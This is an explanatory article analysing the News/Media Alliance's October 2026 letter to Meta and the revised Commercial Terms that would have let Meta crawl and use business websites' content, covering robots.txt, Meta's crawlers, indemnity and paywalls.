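# The News/Media Alliance's letter to Mark Zuckerberg and Meta's pledge to consult publishers on its terms

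## The letter, the pledge and the parties

On 22 October 2026 the News/Media Alliance, a trade association of US newspaper, magazine and digital publishers, demanded that Meta withdraw a revised contract for businesses that use Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp or Messenger. The revision would have let Meta use automated programs to collect material from those businesses' websites. Danielle Coffey, the Alliance's president and chief executive, addressed *An Open Letter to Mark Zuckerberg* (2026) to Meta's chairman and chief executive. The next day Meta postponed the new contract from 30 October to 20 November. On 28 October Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, promised "a full consultation" before any change of policy. Tameez's *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (2026) reports that Meta paused the revision on 5 November and set no new date.

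### The contract and the crawlers

The contract, which Meta calls its Commercial Terms, binds anyone who uses the company's platforms for business, whether or not they buy advertising. Nieman Lab, a Harvard University site that covers the news industry, published the first press report on the revision. *Meta's New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training* (Heer, 2026) quotes Nieman Lab's list of the business accounts covered. Advertisers are on it, but so is any business that runs a page or group, markets to customers by message or works through Meta's business dashboard. A local newspaper that only posts its stories to a Facebook page therefore falls under the same contract as a retailer with a large advertising budget.

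The Commercial Terms are a standard-form contract. Meta publishes a new version with a start date and treats any business that keeps using its platforms after that date as having accepted it. A business that objects has to stop using Meta's products for commercial purposes. This is why the revision alarmed publishers who had no plans to sign anything.

People who buy advertisements through Meta's tools also agree to a separate contract, the Self-Serve Ad Terms. Southern (2026) reported in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* that the ad terms already in force let Meta crawl advertisers' websites, and that the permission extends to training. Publishers that advertise on Facebook had therefore already granted this permission. October's revised Commercial Terms would have asked for a similar one from publishers that buy no advertisements.

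A crawler is a program that automatically visits web pages and copies or indexes what it finds. Search engines use crawlers to build their indexes, and publishers mostly welcome those visits because search results send readers back to them. Scraping is the use of a program to extract text, prices or pictures from web pages and store them for some other use. The Alliance feared that a company would scrape articles to build its own product, which may send no readers back to publishers.

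Website owners customarily refuse crawlers through robots.txt, a plain text file at a fixed address on the site that lists which pages particular crawlers may or may not visit. A line with a crawler's name, followed by a line reading "Disallow: /", means that the crawler should stay off the whole site. A crawler whose operator respects the convention fetches this file first and skips whatever the owner has ruled out. But the file is only a request, so a program can ignore it or use a name the owner has not listed. A registration wall or paywall is a technical barrier, because the server withholds the page until the visitor logs in, so publishers also noticed a phrase in the new terms about Meta creating "test credentials", meaning login details of its own.

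### The Alliance and Meta's spokesman

The Alliance is a nonprofit organisation in Arlington, Virginia. Its press release accompanying the letter, *News Publishers Deliver Letter to Meta Demanding It Withdraw New Harmful Terms* (2026), describes the group as the largest news media trade association. Coffey said it has over 2,000 member publishers in the United States. The Alliance says its members account for nearly 90 percent of the country's daily newspaper circulation and include over 500 magazine and digital-only brands.

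The circulation figure weights each newspaper by its sales, so it shows that the big dailies belong to the Alliance but not what share of the country's newspapers do. Coffey nevertheless based part of her case on small publishers, writing that the harm would fall hardest on local and independent ones because they are the least able to leave Meta's platforms.

The Alliance also has a commercial stake of its own, as one would expect of a trade association. It runs an AI licensing programme, which it lists among its membership services, and Coffey warned Zuckerberg that the new terms could undermine the market in which publishers sell such licences. The Alliance therefore had something to lose when it wrote the letter, though this does not make her reading of the contract wrong.

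Stone spoke publicly for Meta, mostly on X. He first commented on 16 October, the day after Nieman Lab's report. According to an Associated Press story republished in Buchanan (2026), *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping*, Stone wrote that the update would help Meta pull accurate information about products for sale on other companies' websites, to recommend advertisements and content, and was "not about scraping news sites". Meta also said that its use of crawlers was not changing.

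Stone's explanation is plausible, since a company that shows advertisements for trainers has good reason to check the price and stock on the seller's site. But a post on X is not part of the contract, and a contract that covers every business page also covers newspapers unless it includes an exception. Coffey pressed this point, arguing that if Meta meant what Stone had written, it should have no objection to putting that commitment into the terms.

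### From the first statement to the letter

In its first public reaction, a short statement on 16 October, the News/Media Alliance (2026) called the new terms "outrageous and probably illegal". Meta edited the terms that same day, deleting the word "train" from the list of things it might do with the content and limiting future use to "advertising and business products". In her letter to Zuckerberg six days later, Coffey said the revision changed little.

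She asked Meta to withdraw the revised Commercial Terms before 30 October, when they were due to start, and to respond publicly by 26 October. She also asked it to hold talks with the Alliance and publishers about any future changes, including how publishers could opt in to scraping without risking their access to Meta's business products. Finally, she asked it to take notice that, if it adopted the terms anyway, the Alliance's members "do not consent to them and reserve all of their legal rights". She argued that publishers could not decline the terms without giving up Meta's audience, that Meta might use their journalism to build products that compete with them for readers and advertisers, and that once Meta had copied the material, nobody could practically undo the harm.

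In the first sentence of the notice to Meta, Coffey made the refusal of consent conditional on Meta adopting the revised terms. In the next paragraph she dropped the condition and wrote that Meta has no permission to use members' content for any purpose unless they have expressly authorised that use in writing. Read literally, this objection would extend beyond the October revision to crawling that Meta already does, and perhaps to crawling that some members have agreed to under the Self-Serve Ad Terms.

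Elsewhere Coffey was cautious, writing that the terms "appear to require" every business to open its site and that the licence "appears to reach" every article on a publisher's website, as well as articles that readers share. She objected to what the wording would permit, and did not accuse Meta of having collected anything under the new terms, which had not yet taken effect. The letter's boldest claim comes at the end, where she wrote, without naming a statute, that any use of members' content for AI without express written permission is "contrary to applicable law".

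Coffey also did not announce any legal action. *News/Media Alliance gives Meta until Oct 26 to answer on crawling terms* (Rijo, 2026) notes that she mentioned no complaint to an antitrust authority, and that no court or regulator had then found the terms anticompetitive. When asked what would happen if Zuckerberg did not reply, Coffey told the trade publication Digiday, "We're going to start having to make some decisions" (quoted in Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publisher groups challenge Meta scraping terms ahead of Oct. 30 deadline*). As of 3 November, the Associated Press knew of no lawsuit over the terms in the United States.

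The Alliance was also inconsistent about what it wanted withdrawn. Coffey asked Zuckerberg to withdraw the whole of the revised Commercial Terms, but Rijo noticed that in a press release the same day, the Alliance called on Meta to withdraw only "the crawling provision". The revision contained other changes, and Coffey objected to at least one passage outside the crawling language, a requirement that publishers cover Meta against third-party claims over the content. Meta could have met the demand in the press release by removing the crawling provision and still kept that requirement.

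The narrower request is probably closer to what the Alliance cared about. Nearly all of Coffey's argument concerns Section 1, which contains the crawl clause. Near the end, she objected to the terms only "to the extent that they purport to grant Meta any such rights", meaning rights to scrape, access or use members' content from their own websites. A lawyer for Meta could fairly read that sentence as leaving room for a revised contract with the crawl clause removed or rewritten. Her request for talks about future changes supports the same reading, because it presupposes that Meta will try again.

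### Chronology

The dates up to 5 November follow Tameez's account and the letter itself; all fall in 2026.

- 15 October: Nieman Lab publishes the first report on the revised terms.
- 22 October: The Alliance sends its letter to Zuckerberg.
- 23 October: Meta moves the start date from 30 October to 20 November.
- 28 October: Stone promises a full consultation.
- 5 November: Meta pauses the revised terms.
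- 19 November: Reports appear of Meta's plan for the consultation.

Meta's first delay covered both the Self-Serve Ad Terms and the Commercial Terms, but Rijo (2026), in *Meta delays website-crawling terms to Nov 20 after publisher complaints*, found that Meta's preview page for the United Kingdom still gave 30 October as the start date that evening. A British publisher who checked the contract but not the news would have thought the terms would start in a week.

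Stone posted his promise on 28 October, two days after the deadline Coffey had set for a public answer. Tameez gives that date, and *Meta weighs delaying 'alarming' new business terms as backlash grows* (Bell, 2026) reported the promise the same day, though the Associated Press put Meta's response on 29 October. Stone addressed the promise to publishers and the industry at large, not to the Alliance. Other groups had also written to Meta, including WAN-IFRA, a world association of news publishers, which sent its letter on the same day as Coffey's.

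Meta's pause of 5 November went further than the Alliance's request by covering four documents: the Commercial Terms, the Self-Serve Ad Terms, the Product Catalog Terms and the Ad Creative Generative AI Terms. Meta took down the preview of the new Commercial Terms and told businesses, in a note in its Business Help Center, that the existing terms remained in effect and that it was still consulting "stakeholders". But it did not announce that it had abandoned the revision, and Coffey's first request had been for Meta to withdraw it.

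## What the revised terms would have let Meta collect and use

In one sentence of the crawl clause, a business authorised Meta to crawl certain websites, and in another, Meta set out what it could do with the content. *Meta Removes Commercial Terms Language Experts Said Allowed Scraping of News Sites* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of other outlets' reporting, quotes both sentences from the first version.

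### Who could crawl, and where

A business would have given permission to Meta "or any entity acting on our behalf", so a contractor gathering web data for Meta could have relied on it too. The permission covered "automated software" of any sort. Meta's examples ranged from web scrapers to "user agents", a broad term for programs that request web pages, including ordinary browsers. Meta could also have created test credentials, which could be used on pages behind a login.

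The revised terms would have let Meta's software do seven things, including "index", "cache" and "collect". Indexing a page means recording its contents so that a search can find it. Caching it means keeping a copy, so Meta could have stored whole articles as well as read them. The permission covered "any content available through" the sites, which on a newspaper's website includes photographs, video and readers' comments. Coffey objected in the News/Media Alliance's letter that publishers would have to give Meta access even to what their own users had posted.

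The clause covered two groups of websites. The first was sites "associated with your products or services". For a shoe shop, this most naturally means the online store, but a newspaper's product is its journalism, so its whole news site qualifies. Meta also wrote "associated with" rather than "owned by", which could include sites that other companies run for the business, such as a ticket shop or a digital edition on another company's domain.

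The second group covered pages "made available through your or users' use" of Meta's products, and Meta did not limit "users" to the business's own customers or followers. Anyone who pastes a link into a Facebook post has arguably made that page available through Facebook. Read literally, the phrase covers almost any page that anyone has shared on Meta's platforms.

Contract law limits that literal reading, because a business cannot give permission on behalf of a stranger. If a bakery's customer shares a magazine article on the bakery's Facebook page, the bakery's contract with Meta does not bind the magazine. The magazine would be bound only if it held a business account itself. But this limit protects few publishers, since Nieman Lab reported, according to Bot Mutiny, that virtually every news organisation has at least one such account.

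Meta may have had an ordinary reason for the phrase. When somebody shares a link, Facebook's software has to fetch the page to show a headline and a picture from it. A permission to fetch shared links for previews would have been enough for that, but Meta wrote a much wider one.

Meta could "periodically pull updates" from the sites, and the clause set no interval, page limit or end date. Repeat visits make sense for a shop, where prices and stock change, but on a news site they would give Meta a continuing supply of new reporting. Slashdot's *Meta May Use Sweeping New Commercial TOS to Avoid Millions* (2026), which excerpts a report by the technology site Ars Technica, notes that publishers might otherwise charge Meta millions for such continual access.

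The wording does not single out news. *Meta updates Terms of Service amid concerns around data scraping* (Hutchinson, 2026) credits Stephen Beale of The Steampunk Explorer, a site for steampunk enthusiasts, with pointing out earlier in October that the new language seemed to go beyond the existing terms.

### What Meta could do with the content

The first version let Meta use the content to provide and protect what it calls the Meta Company Products, and also to develop, improve, research and train them. Ars Technica reported that the terms never mentioned AI, and that readers inferred AI use from the word "train" and the references to automated crawling. But Nieman Lab found that Meta's definition of Meta Company Products includes "AI at Meta". Permission to improve those products is therefore, on its face, permission to improve Meta's AI, even without the word "train".

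Nieman Lab showed the terms to three legal experts. James Grimmelmann, a professor of digital and information law at Cornell, gave the firmest reading. He said that for news publishers the wording was clearly "permission to Meta to train AI on any content from their sites", and that Meta could perhaps also use some of that content to compete with them. In a summary that Heer quotes, Nieman Lab wrote more cautiously that the terms "could be used to argue" that Meta may scrape news sites and train its AI on the results.

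The revised terms were ambiguous about which products Meta could use the content for. After "the Meta Company Products, services, and features", Meta added "provided under these Commercial Terms and any other applicable supplemental terms". If the added words qualify the whole list, Meta could use the content only for the products that businesses receive under the contract, such as advertising tools and business messaging. If they qualify only "services, and features", Meta could use it for everything it makes.

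Meta says it meant the narrow reading. Daniel Roberts, a Meta spokesperson, told The Verge that the crawling terms "only applied to our ads and business products". The ambiguity could even have helped a publisher in court, since US courts often interpret unclear wording in a standard-form contract against the company that drafted it. But that would be of little help to a local paper that learned what Meta was doing a year later and then had to pay for the lawsuit.

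There is also an ordinary explanation for "train". Facebook uses machine-learning models to help decide which advertisements people see, and a company might well want to train those models on product pages. But Meta did not distinguish between training a model that ranks advertisements and a chatbot that answers questions about the news.

### The edit of 16 October

Reports differ on when Meta removed the word. Tameez gives 16 October. Heer (2026), in *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again*, quotes Nieman Lab's 17 October report that Meta published the revision on "Friday afternoon", which was the 16th. Bot Mutiny, relying on The Verge, gives Saturday 17 October. The 16th is more likely, because Nieman Lab was following the document closely and its two reports agree.

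Under the new wording, Meta could use the content to "develop, improve, research, and maintain advertising and business products". The deletion of "train" was the less important of the two changes, though it attracted the headlines. Engineers develop and improve an AI model by training it, and both of those verbs stayed. If Meta had wanted to rule out training, it could have added a promise not to do it.

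The limit to "advertising and business products" is a real concession. On a natural reading, it excludes Meta AI, the company's general-purpose assistant, and so removes the use that publishers feared most. But Meta did not define the phrase, as Coffey noted in her letter, and some of its business products are generative AI. One of the four documents Meta was updating is called the Ad Creative Generative AI Terms, and Coffey wrote that the revised Commercial Terms incorporate Meta's Business Agents tools by reference.

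If Meta built a tool that writes advertising copy, it could use a newspaper's prose to develop it, because the tool would be an advertising product. AI companies often build several products on one underlying model, and the new wording did not prevent Meta from using the improved model in its general assistant too. Grimmelmann, quoted by Coffey, had something like this breadth in mind when he called the phrase "still broad enough to drive a truck through".

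Grimmelmann's first comment, about clear permission to train AI, describes a sentence that Meta later replaced when it edited the terms. Some coverage was also out of date. *Meta Commercial Terms allow AI crawling from Oct 30* (Kubicki, 2026) still listed training among the permitted uses on 18 October.

One paragraph of Coffey's letter has the same problem. On 22 October, six days after the edit, she wrote in the present tense that the terms give Meta permission to "provide, develop, improve, research, and maintain Meta Company Products" with publishers' content. This combines the scope of the first version with the verbs of the second, so it matches neither. In the next paragraph she quoted the newer wording and argued that it changed little. A reader who stopped before then would think Meta was still claiming the right to use articles for every product it makes, including the Meta AI assistant.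 Her complaint that the new phrase has no definition is a stronger argument.

Meta's edit narrowed what the company could do with the content but left the permission to crawl unchanged, so Meta could still collect as much as before. On 18 October Bot Mutiny could not establish whether that half of the clause had survived, but Coffey quoted it in her letter four days later, including the part about test credentials.

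### Four texts compared

Kubicki compares the first version with the contracts already in force. The table adds the 16 October version. Its last column is about a local newspaper that has a Facebook page but buys no advertisements.

| Text | Whom it binds | Sites Meta may crawl | Permitted uses | Articles it reaches at the local newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial Terms, 6 March 2024 (in force) | Anyone who uses Meta's products for business | None: no crawl clause | None | None |
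| Self-Serve Ad Terms, 22 August 2025 (in force) | Buyers of ads through Meta's own tools | Advertisers' domains and URLs | Include training | None, unless the paper buys an ad |
| Revised Commercial Terms, first version | Anyone who uses Meta's products for business | Sites associated with the business, and pages available through its or users' use of Meta's products | Provide, develop, improve, research, train and maintain the integrity of Meta Company Products | All |
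| Revised Commercial Terms, 16 October | The same | The same | Develop, improve, research and maintain "advertising and business products" | All |

The second row makes Meta's concession somewhat less significant. Meta removed "train" from a contract that had not started but kept its ad terms, which, Southern reported, already allowed it to train on advertisers' websites. The pause of 5 November did not change that older permission, so publishers that advertise on Facebook gained nothing from it on this point.

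The older permission is also narrower because it covers the advertiser's own domains and URLs and has no equivalent of the phrase about "users' use". Kubicki found that Meta also planned to put the wider permission into the new Self-Serve Ad Terms from 30 October. Advertisers would then have given Meta permission to crawl more sites, and Southern (2026), in *Meta's New Terms Expand Crawling Rights Beyond Advertisers*, accordingly described the revision as widening rights that ad buyers had already granted.

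### The local newspaper

Suppose the newspaper publishes forty stories a week on its website and keeps fifteen years of older stories in an open archive. It posts ten of the forty to its Facebook page. A reader shares an eleventh, a report on a school board vote that the paper had not posted.

Under the Commercial Terms of March 2024, the paper has not given Meta permission to crawl these stories. Meta's crawlers might visit the open site anyway, but Meta could not cite this contract as permission if the paper complained. Meta can already train AI on ordinary users' public posts, the Associated Press reported. But a newspaper's Facebook post often contains only a headline, a picture and a link, while the reporting stays on the paper's own site.

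The Self-Serve Ad Terms do not apply either, until the editor pays to promote a story. If she spends any amount, even $20, through Meta's tools to show the school board report to more local people, the paper becomes an advertiser. Meta may then crawl the paper's domain, which holds all forty stories and the archive, and use what it finds for training.

Under the first revised version, the paper would not have needed to buy anything. Its website is associated with its service, so Meta could have collected all forty stories and the archive, not just the ten stories on the Facebook page, and used them for training. Keeping the page but no longer posting links would not have prevented this.

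The clause would have covered the story that the reader shared both because it is on the paper's website and because a user made it available through Facebook. The second reason adds nothing for the paper's own site, but it could matter if the paper also publishes elsewhere, for instance by letting a regional partner run the school board report on the partner's website. The paper's contract might then purport to cover a page that the partner controls, although the partner would have a good argument that the paper had no power to agree to that.

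After the edit of 16 October, Meta could still have collected the same stories, but it could no longer have claimed a right to use them for all its products. Even so, if Meta had used the school board report to develop a tool that writes advertisements for local businesses, the paper would have struggled to show that this fell outside the contract.

### Meta's explanation against the text

One of Meta's three defenses of the revision was Stone's explanation that the company wanted accurate information about products for sale. This fits part of the clause well. The words "associated with your products or services" suit a retailer, as does the permission to return for updates. A crawler also cannot always tell in advance which pages of a site list products, so it may have to visit many pages to find them. This gives Meta a fair reason for asking to visit a whole domain.

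Stone's explanation does not show why Meta needed to use "any content" from those pages. A company that wants prices, descriptions and stock levels can name them in the contract and agree to discard the rest. Stone described the purpose as "not about scraping news sites", but Meta did not write that into either version of the terms. The 16 October edit brought the terms closer to his explanation but still did not exclude news sites or limit collection to product information.

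Meta's second defence, which a spokesperson emailed to Nieman Lab, was that the update only consolidated crawling language previously scattered across several sets of terms, including those for generative AI in advertising. That may well be where the wording came from, but moving a permission from a contract for advertisers into one for every business extends it to people who never gave it. A local newspaper, for example, would have become subject to a crawl clause for the first time.

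The same statement is also some evidence against reading the edited terms narrowly. If Meta took part of the crawling language from its terms for generative AI in advertising, then that language was meant partly for generative AI, and it would be odd to read "advertising and business products" as excluding it.

In Meta's third defence, Stone and Roberts stated that there was "no change to how Meta uses web crawlers". This can be true even if the terms greatly expanded what Meta was allowed to do, because a company can obtain a permission and not use it. Coffey wrote that Meta had said the update "changes nothing", and replied that the language was a clear change from the prior terms. She was right about the language, but Stone and Roberts had been talking about crawlers. Their statement covered what Meta was doing in October 2026, and a publisher signing a contract with no end date would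 reasonably want to know what Meta would do in later years too.

### What permission would have added to copyright law

The experts Nieman Lab consulted cautioned that training AI on the content would still depend on unsettled questions of fair use, the US copyright doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. This uncertainty limits what the clause could have achieved, but it also explains why a company might want one. If courts decide that training on news articles is not fair use, an AI developer needs a licence, and Meta could have argued that the clause gave it one. If courts decide that it is fair use, Meta needs no copyright licence, but it could still have cited the contract against a publisher that objected to the crawling itself.

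Heer reached a similar view on the day of Nieman Lab's first report, calling the terms a way to insulate Meta from fair use arguments that have had mixed results in US courts. Heer was guessing at Meta's motive, and Meta gave a different reason, but the terms would have had much the same legal effect whatever Meta intended.

Maria Pallante, president and chief executive of the Association of American Publishers, argued that by putting the terms forward Meta was "implicitly acknowledging that permission is required" to use creative works in its products. This overstates the case, because companies often obtain permissions they believe they do not need when a contract is cheaper than a lawsuit. Meta also had some grounds for confidence after winning a copyright case in 2025. Pallante's argument might embarrass Meta in court, but a judge would be unlikely to treat a precautionary contract as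 an admission that permission was required.

The other two experts said less about the scope of the permission. Matt Topic, who practises media and intellectual property law at the firm Loevy & Loevy, thought it "a remarkable provision to bury" in terms of service. He was not certain that a court would enforce it, but advised publishers to assume that one would. Benjamin Sobel, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, focused on how Meta had made crawling a condition of using its business products.

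### The indemnity in Section 6a

Coffey also wrote in a footnote to her letter that Section 6a requires publishers to indemnify Meta against claims that third parties bring over the use of "such content" on the Meta Company Products. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, often including legal costs. She called the terms an "impossible warranty", by which she presumably meant a promise that the publisher has the right to license everything on its site.

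Newspapers often cannot promise that. A local paper's website probably carries wire stories, agency photographs, a syndicated crossword and columns by freelancers. The paper has bought the right to publish this material, but its agreements may well forbid it to pass that right on. On Coffey's reading, if Meta's crawler copied an agency photograph from the site, Meta used it to develop an advertising tool, and the agency sued Meta, Meta could make the newspaper pay. The agency might also have a claim against the paper for claiming to license a picture it did not own.

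Coffey's reading depends on what "such content" means, and she paraphrased Section 6a without quoting it. Platforms commonly ask businesses to indemnify them for material the businesses upload, which is reasonable because the business chose the material and is best placed to know who owns it. Section 6a is an ordinary term if it covers only uploads, but if it also covers what Meta's crawlers collect, the newspaper would be indemnifying Meta for Meta's own choices about which pages to copy and what to build with them. Coffey did not say whether the Commercial Terms of 2024 contain a similar indemnity. Even if they do, adding the crawl clause could have made that indemnity much more expensive for the newspaper, because it would then have covered the paper's whole website as well as its Facebook posts.

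## Whether publishers could block Meta's crawlers

Meta told publishers they could still keep its crawlers out with robots.txt. According to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Publishers face Oct. 30 deadline over Meta's updated crawling terms*, a spokesperson told Press Gazette, a British trade publication, that the update did not override preferences set in that file. Coffey answered in her letter that blocking was "not a practical option". Each claim is true of only some of Meta's crawlers.

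### Meta's five crawlers

Meta names five crawlers in its developer documentation, last updated on 21 May 2026. Each crawler sends a short label, called a user agent string, with every request for a page. Site owners use these labels to set rules for particular crawlers.

| Crawler | Purpose, according to Meta | Stated exception to robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| FacebookExternalHit | Fetches the title, description and picture for a link that someone shares | May bypass the file for security or integrity checks, such as looking for malware |
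| Meta-ExternalAds | Improving advertising and other business products | None |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | Training foundation AI models, or improving products by indexing content | None |
| Meta-WebIndexer | Improving search results in Meta AI | None |
| Meta-ExternalFetcher | Fetches individual links at a user's request, and helps Meta evaluate and improve AI agents | May bypass the file |

Meta tells site owners that a "disallow" rule in robots.txt will block these crawlers, and it states exceptions for only two of them. By Meta's account, then, the crawlers for ads, AI training and AI search all obey robots.txt. PPC Land's *meta externalagent* groups the training crawler with OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot as bulk collectors that site owners can expect to obey the file.

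In an earlier version of its documentation, Meta justified the exception for Meta-ExternalFetcher by saying that a user had initiated the fetch. The current description adds "evaluating and improving agentic AI capabilities", which means work on AI that carries out tasks such as navigating a website. When a reader asks Meta AI to open an article, the software does roughly what the reader's browser would do, so there is a fair case for treating the visit like a reader's. The case is weaker if Meta fetches the page to improve its own software. The crawler fetches individual links, so it is unlikely to be used to copy an archive, but publishers cannot rely on robots.txt to stop it.

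### A file that blocks AI training

Suppose the local newspaper with the school board report wants link previews and advertising but does not want Meta to train AI on its stories. The editor could put this in the paper's robots.txt file:

```
User-agent: meta-externalagent
Disallow: /

User-agent: facebookexternalhit
Allow: /

User-agent: meta-externalads
Allow: /
```

The last four lines matter only if the file also contains a general rule against all crawlers, because a crawler may visit any page that no rule forbids. After an editor changes the file, Meta's crawlers may keep using a stored copy of the old version for up to 24 hours.

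After that, Meta-ExternalAgent should fetch robots.txt, detect the "Disallow: /" rule under its name, and crawl none of the stories. When a reader shares the school board report, FacebookExternalHit fetches the page and Facebook shows the headline and picture as before. Meta-ExternalAds may crawl all forty of the week's stories and the fifteen-year archive.

The editor has not mentioned Meta-WebIndexer, so it may also read everything, and Meta AI can then use the paper's reporting to answer questions. Two more lines would block it, but Meta says that allowing this crawler helps it cite and link to a site's content in Meta AI's responses. Meta-ExternalFetcher may still open the school board report if a user asks for it, regardless of what the editor writes.

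The robots.txt file therefore works as Meta said it would for training, provided Meta uses each crawler only for its listed purpose. It doesn't affect copies Meta has already made, or stories on another company's domain, where that company controls the file.

Large publishers already block Meta's AI training crawler. Digiday checked the robots.txt files of the Guardian, the Washington Post, the Financial Times, the New York Times and News UK, and found that all of them blocked the main crawler for Llama, Meta's family of AI models. Publishers believed that they could not fully block Google's AI crawler without endangering their search rankings, but saw no such risk with Meta's. Coffey's broadest claim, that publishers cannot practically block "Meta's crawlers" without harming their ability to promote content, evidently does not hold for the training crawler.

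### The ads crawler

Coffey's narrower objection in the News/Media Alliance's letter was to the Meta-ExternalAds crawler. She argued that publishers generally have to allow it for their advertising to work, and that the terms set no limit on how Meta could use what the crawler collects.

Coffey cited no source for the first half of that argument. Meta warns in its documentation that Facebook cannot display a shared page if the preview crawler fails to read it within a few seconds, but it gives no similar warning about the ads crawler. Her claim is still plausible, because an advertising company has good reason to inspect the page an advertisement links to, and might reject or poorly target the advertisement if it cannot read that page.

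Figures on blocking are consistent with her claim but don't prove it. *What is meta-externalads?*, a page from Dark Visitors, a service that tracks automated visitors to websites, reports that 1 percent of top websites blocked the ads crawler in July 2026. An earlier Dark Visitors page puts the share at 6 percent for the link-preview crawler, and Mean CEO's *Using Facebook or Instagram for Business?*, a blog post for entrepreneurs, puts it at 19 percent for the training crawler. Site owners may leave the ads crawler alone because they need it, but they may also never have heard of it. A shop that wants Meta to know its prices also has no reason to block it.

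The second half of the argument is sound. Meta describes the ads crawler's purpose in nearly the same words as the edited terms of 16 October, in which it claimed the right to use the content to develop "advertising and business products". A publisher that blocked Meta-ExternalAgent but allowed Meta-ExternalAds would have kept out the crawler for foundation models and admitted the one that matched the new permission. Meta also did not commit in the contract to keeping the two collections separate. It sets out the crawlers' different purposes only in its documentation, which it can change at any time.

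However, the objection is weaker against the October revision than Coffey suggested. A newspaper with no ads on Facebook can block the ads crawler without losing any, and the publishers that need this crawler had already let Meta crawl their sites under the ad terms Southern described.

Coffey also treated blocking as a matter of all or nothing, although robots.txt can open part of a site. Meta's own sample file allows a crawler everywhere except one directory. A newspaper that advertises only its subscriptions could do the reverse:

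```
User-agent: meta-externalads
Allow: /subscribe/
Disallow: /
```

The ads crawler could then check the subscription page but not read the journalism. This would be more awkward for a paper that promotes individual stories, because the editor would have to add the address of each one. Meta's crawler might not detect the change until the next day, when the story could be stale.

Link previews are probably the better example of Coffey's point about promotion. A link on Facebook with no headline or picture attracts few readers, so hardly any publisher can realistically block FacebookExternalHit, whether or not it advertises. In Meta's sample request, the range is roughly the first half-megabyte of a page. The text of a 1,000-word story takes up about six kilobytes, so the crawler will usually receive the whole story along with the title.

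Meta says the preview crawler mainly gathers information such as the title, description and thumbnail. But the crawl clause did not distinguish between material collected by different crawlers. Meta's instructions seem to allow a site to send the preview crawler only the properties it needs, so a publisher with enough engineers could withhold the article text, though a weekly paper with one part-time web developer is unlikely to try.

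### What Meta did not promise in the terms

The documentation describes how Meta's crawlers behave now, but Coffey pointed out that Meta had not confirmed in the terms that it would follow robots.txt. Heer quotes Nieman Lab's summary of the legal experts it consulted, who thought the revised terms could supersede robots.txt files.

Publishers had reason to worry because the crawl clause authorised Meta to crawl their sites, with no exception for pages that robots.txt rules out. If a publisher then used robots.txt to ask Meta not to crawl, that request would conflict with the contract, and Meta could argue that the contract took precedence. The publisher could reasonably reply that Meta had told the press the opposite, but it might have to make that argument in court.

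Robots.txt also lacks legal weight and has largely served as a warning, according to Bloomberg Government's *Websites Turn to Charging AI Scrapers They’ve Struggled to Block*. Some websites therefore add a ban on scraping to their terms of use, which gives them grounds to sue under statutes such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against computer hacking. Liability under that law depends on whether access was authorised, so a publisher would find it hard to bring such a claim against Meta after accepting a clause that begins "You authorize us".

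Coffey also pointed out that Meta did not promise to use only identified bots. A site owner who doesn't know a crawler's name can block it only by blocking every crawler she has not listed, which may shut out useful ones too. Meta describes the five crawlers in its documentation as its "most common" ones, so the list may not be complete. The clause also allowed contractors' crawlers, which could use names unconnected to Meta.

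Publishers have been late to learn the name of a Meta crawler before. Meta-ExternalAgent appeared in July 2024 and Meta added it to its documentation towards the end of that month, but according to PPC Land the update went largely unnoticed until Fortune reported it on 20 August. A publisher that blocked crawlers by name and relied on the press to learn of new ones would have left its site open to Meta-ExternalAgent for about three weeks after the update.

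### Whether crawlers follow the file

An expert quoted by Bloomberg Government said that most scraping bots now "ignore it". If so, many AI companies and data brokers scrape sites regardless of the owner's instructions. But this is one person's judgement, unsupported by a count, and it concerns scraping bots in general rather than Meta in particular. Meta has more to lose by ignoring it than an anonymous scraper does, because Meta publishes its crawlers' names and has told publishers that blocking them by name works.

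Dark Visitors expects the ads crawler to follow robots.txt, but its listing does not give a measured rate of compliance. The blocking figures do not measure compliance either. If 19 percent of top websites tell Meta-ExternalAgent to stay away, this shows what their owners want, not how often the crawler complies.

A publisher can check its server logs to test whether Meta complies. After adding the rule, it would wait a day for Meta's stored copy to expire, then count the requests for forbidden pages made under the name meta-externalagent. Some of these may not come from Meta, because any program can use that name. The publisher can identify them by comparing the requests' IP addresses with those of Meta's network. Meta gave a command for listing its addresses in an earlier version of its documentation, and warned that they change often.

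Suppose she finds 1,000 such requests in a week, 700 of them from addresses outside Meta's network. The other 300 would be good evidence that Meta's crawler had broken the rule. If none came from Meta's network, she would know that the crawler had obeyed the file under its own name that week, but not whether a contractor had read the same pages under another name from its own addresses. The revised terms would have permitted that.

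According to Mean CEO, Meta's crawler accounted for 7.5 percent of all traffic from AI and search crawlers in July 2025, so even a low rate of noncompliance with publishers' blocks could involve a great many pages.

### Registration walls and paywalls

Publishers that do not trust robots.txt can put their articles behind a login. A registration wall requires a reader to open a free account, usually with an email address and password. The server then gives the reader's browser a small file called a cookie and sends the full article only to browsers that present it.

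A program can go through the same steps. It fills in the form with an address its operator controls, opens the confirmation email, receives the cookie and requests one article after another as if it were a reader. Pachal (2026) reports in *Meta's scraping fight shows nobody has set the rules for AI agents* that James Grimmelmann, the Cornell law professor, said the phrase "test credentials" would let Meta do this by signing up as a fake user.

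Test accounts have ordinary uses. Some shops show prices only to logged-in customers, and a company that builds advertising tools may want to check that such a page works. Pachal thought Meta's reasons for the update were probably mundane, but he found this phrase hard to explain that way. Meta could have limited the credentials to shops, or to sites that had agreed to a test.

A paywall is harder to pass because an account alone does not unlock the articles. Coffey wrote that Meta had not said whether its test credentials would extend to paywalls, citing Nieman Lab's report that the company had declined to answer. Meta might have wanted to avoid committing itself, or its press office might not have known.

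Meta could get past some paywalls without paying. Many newspapers give registered readers a few free articles a month. If the local paper allowed five, Meta could read everything it publishes with about thirty-five accounts, and the clause did not limit how many accounts Meta could create. Meta could also buy one subscription and use it to copy every story. Publishers often forbid this in their subscription terms, but Meta could have cited the crawl clause as permission. Nobody has shown that Meta planned to do either.

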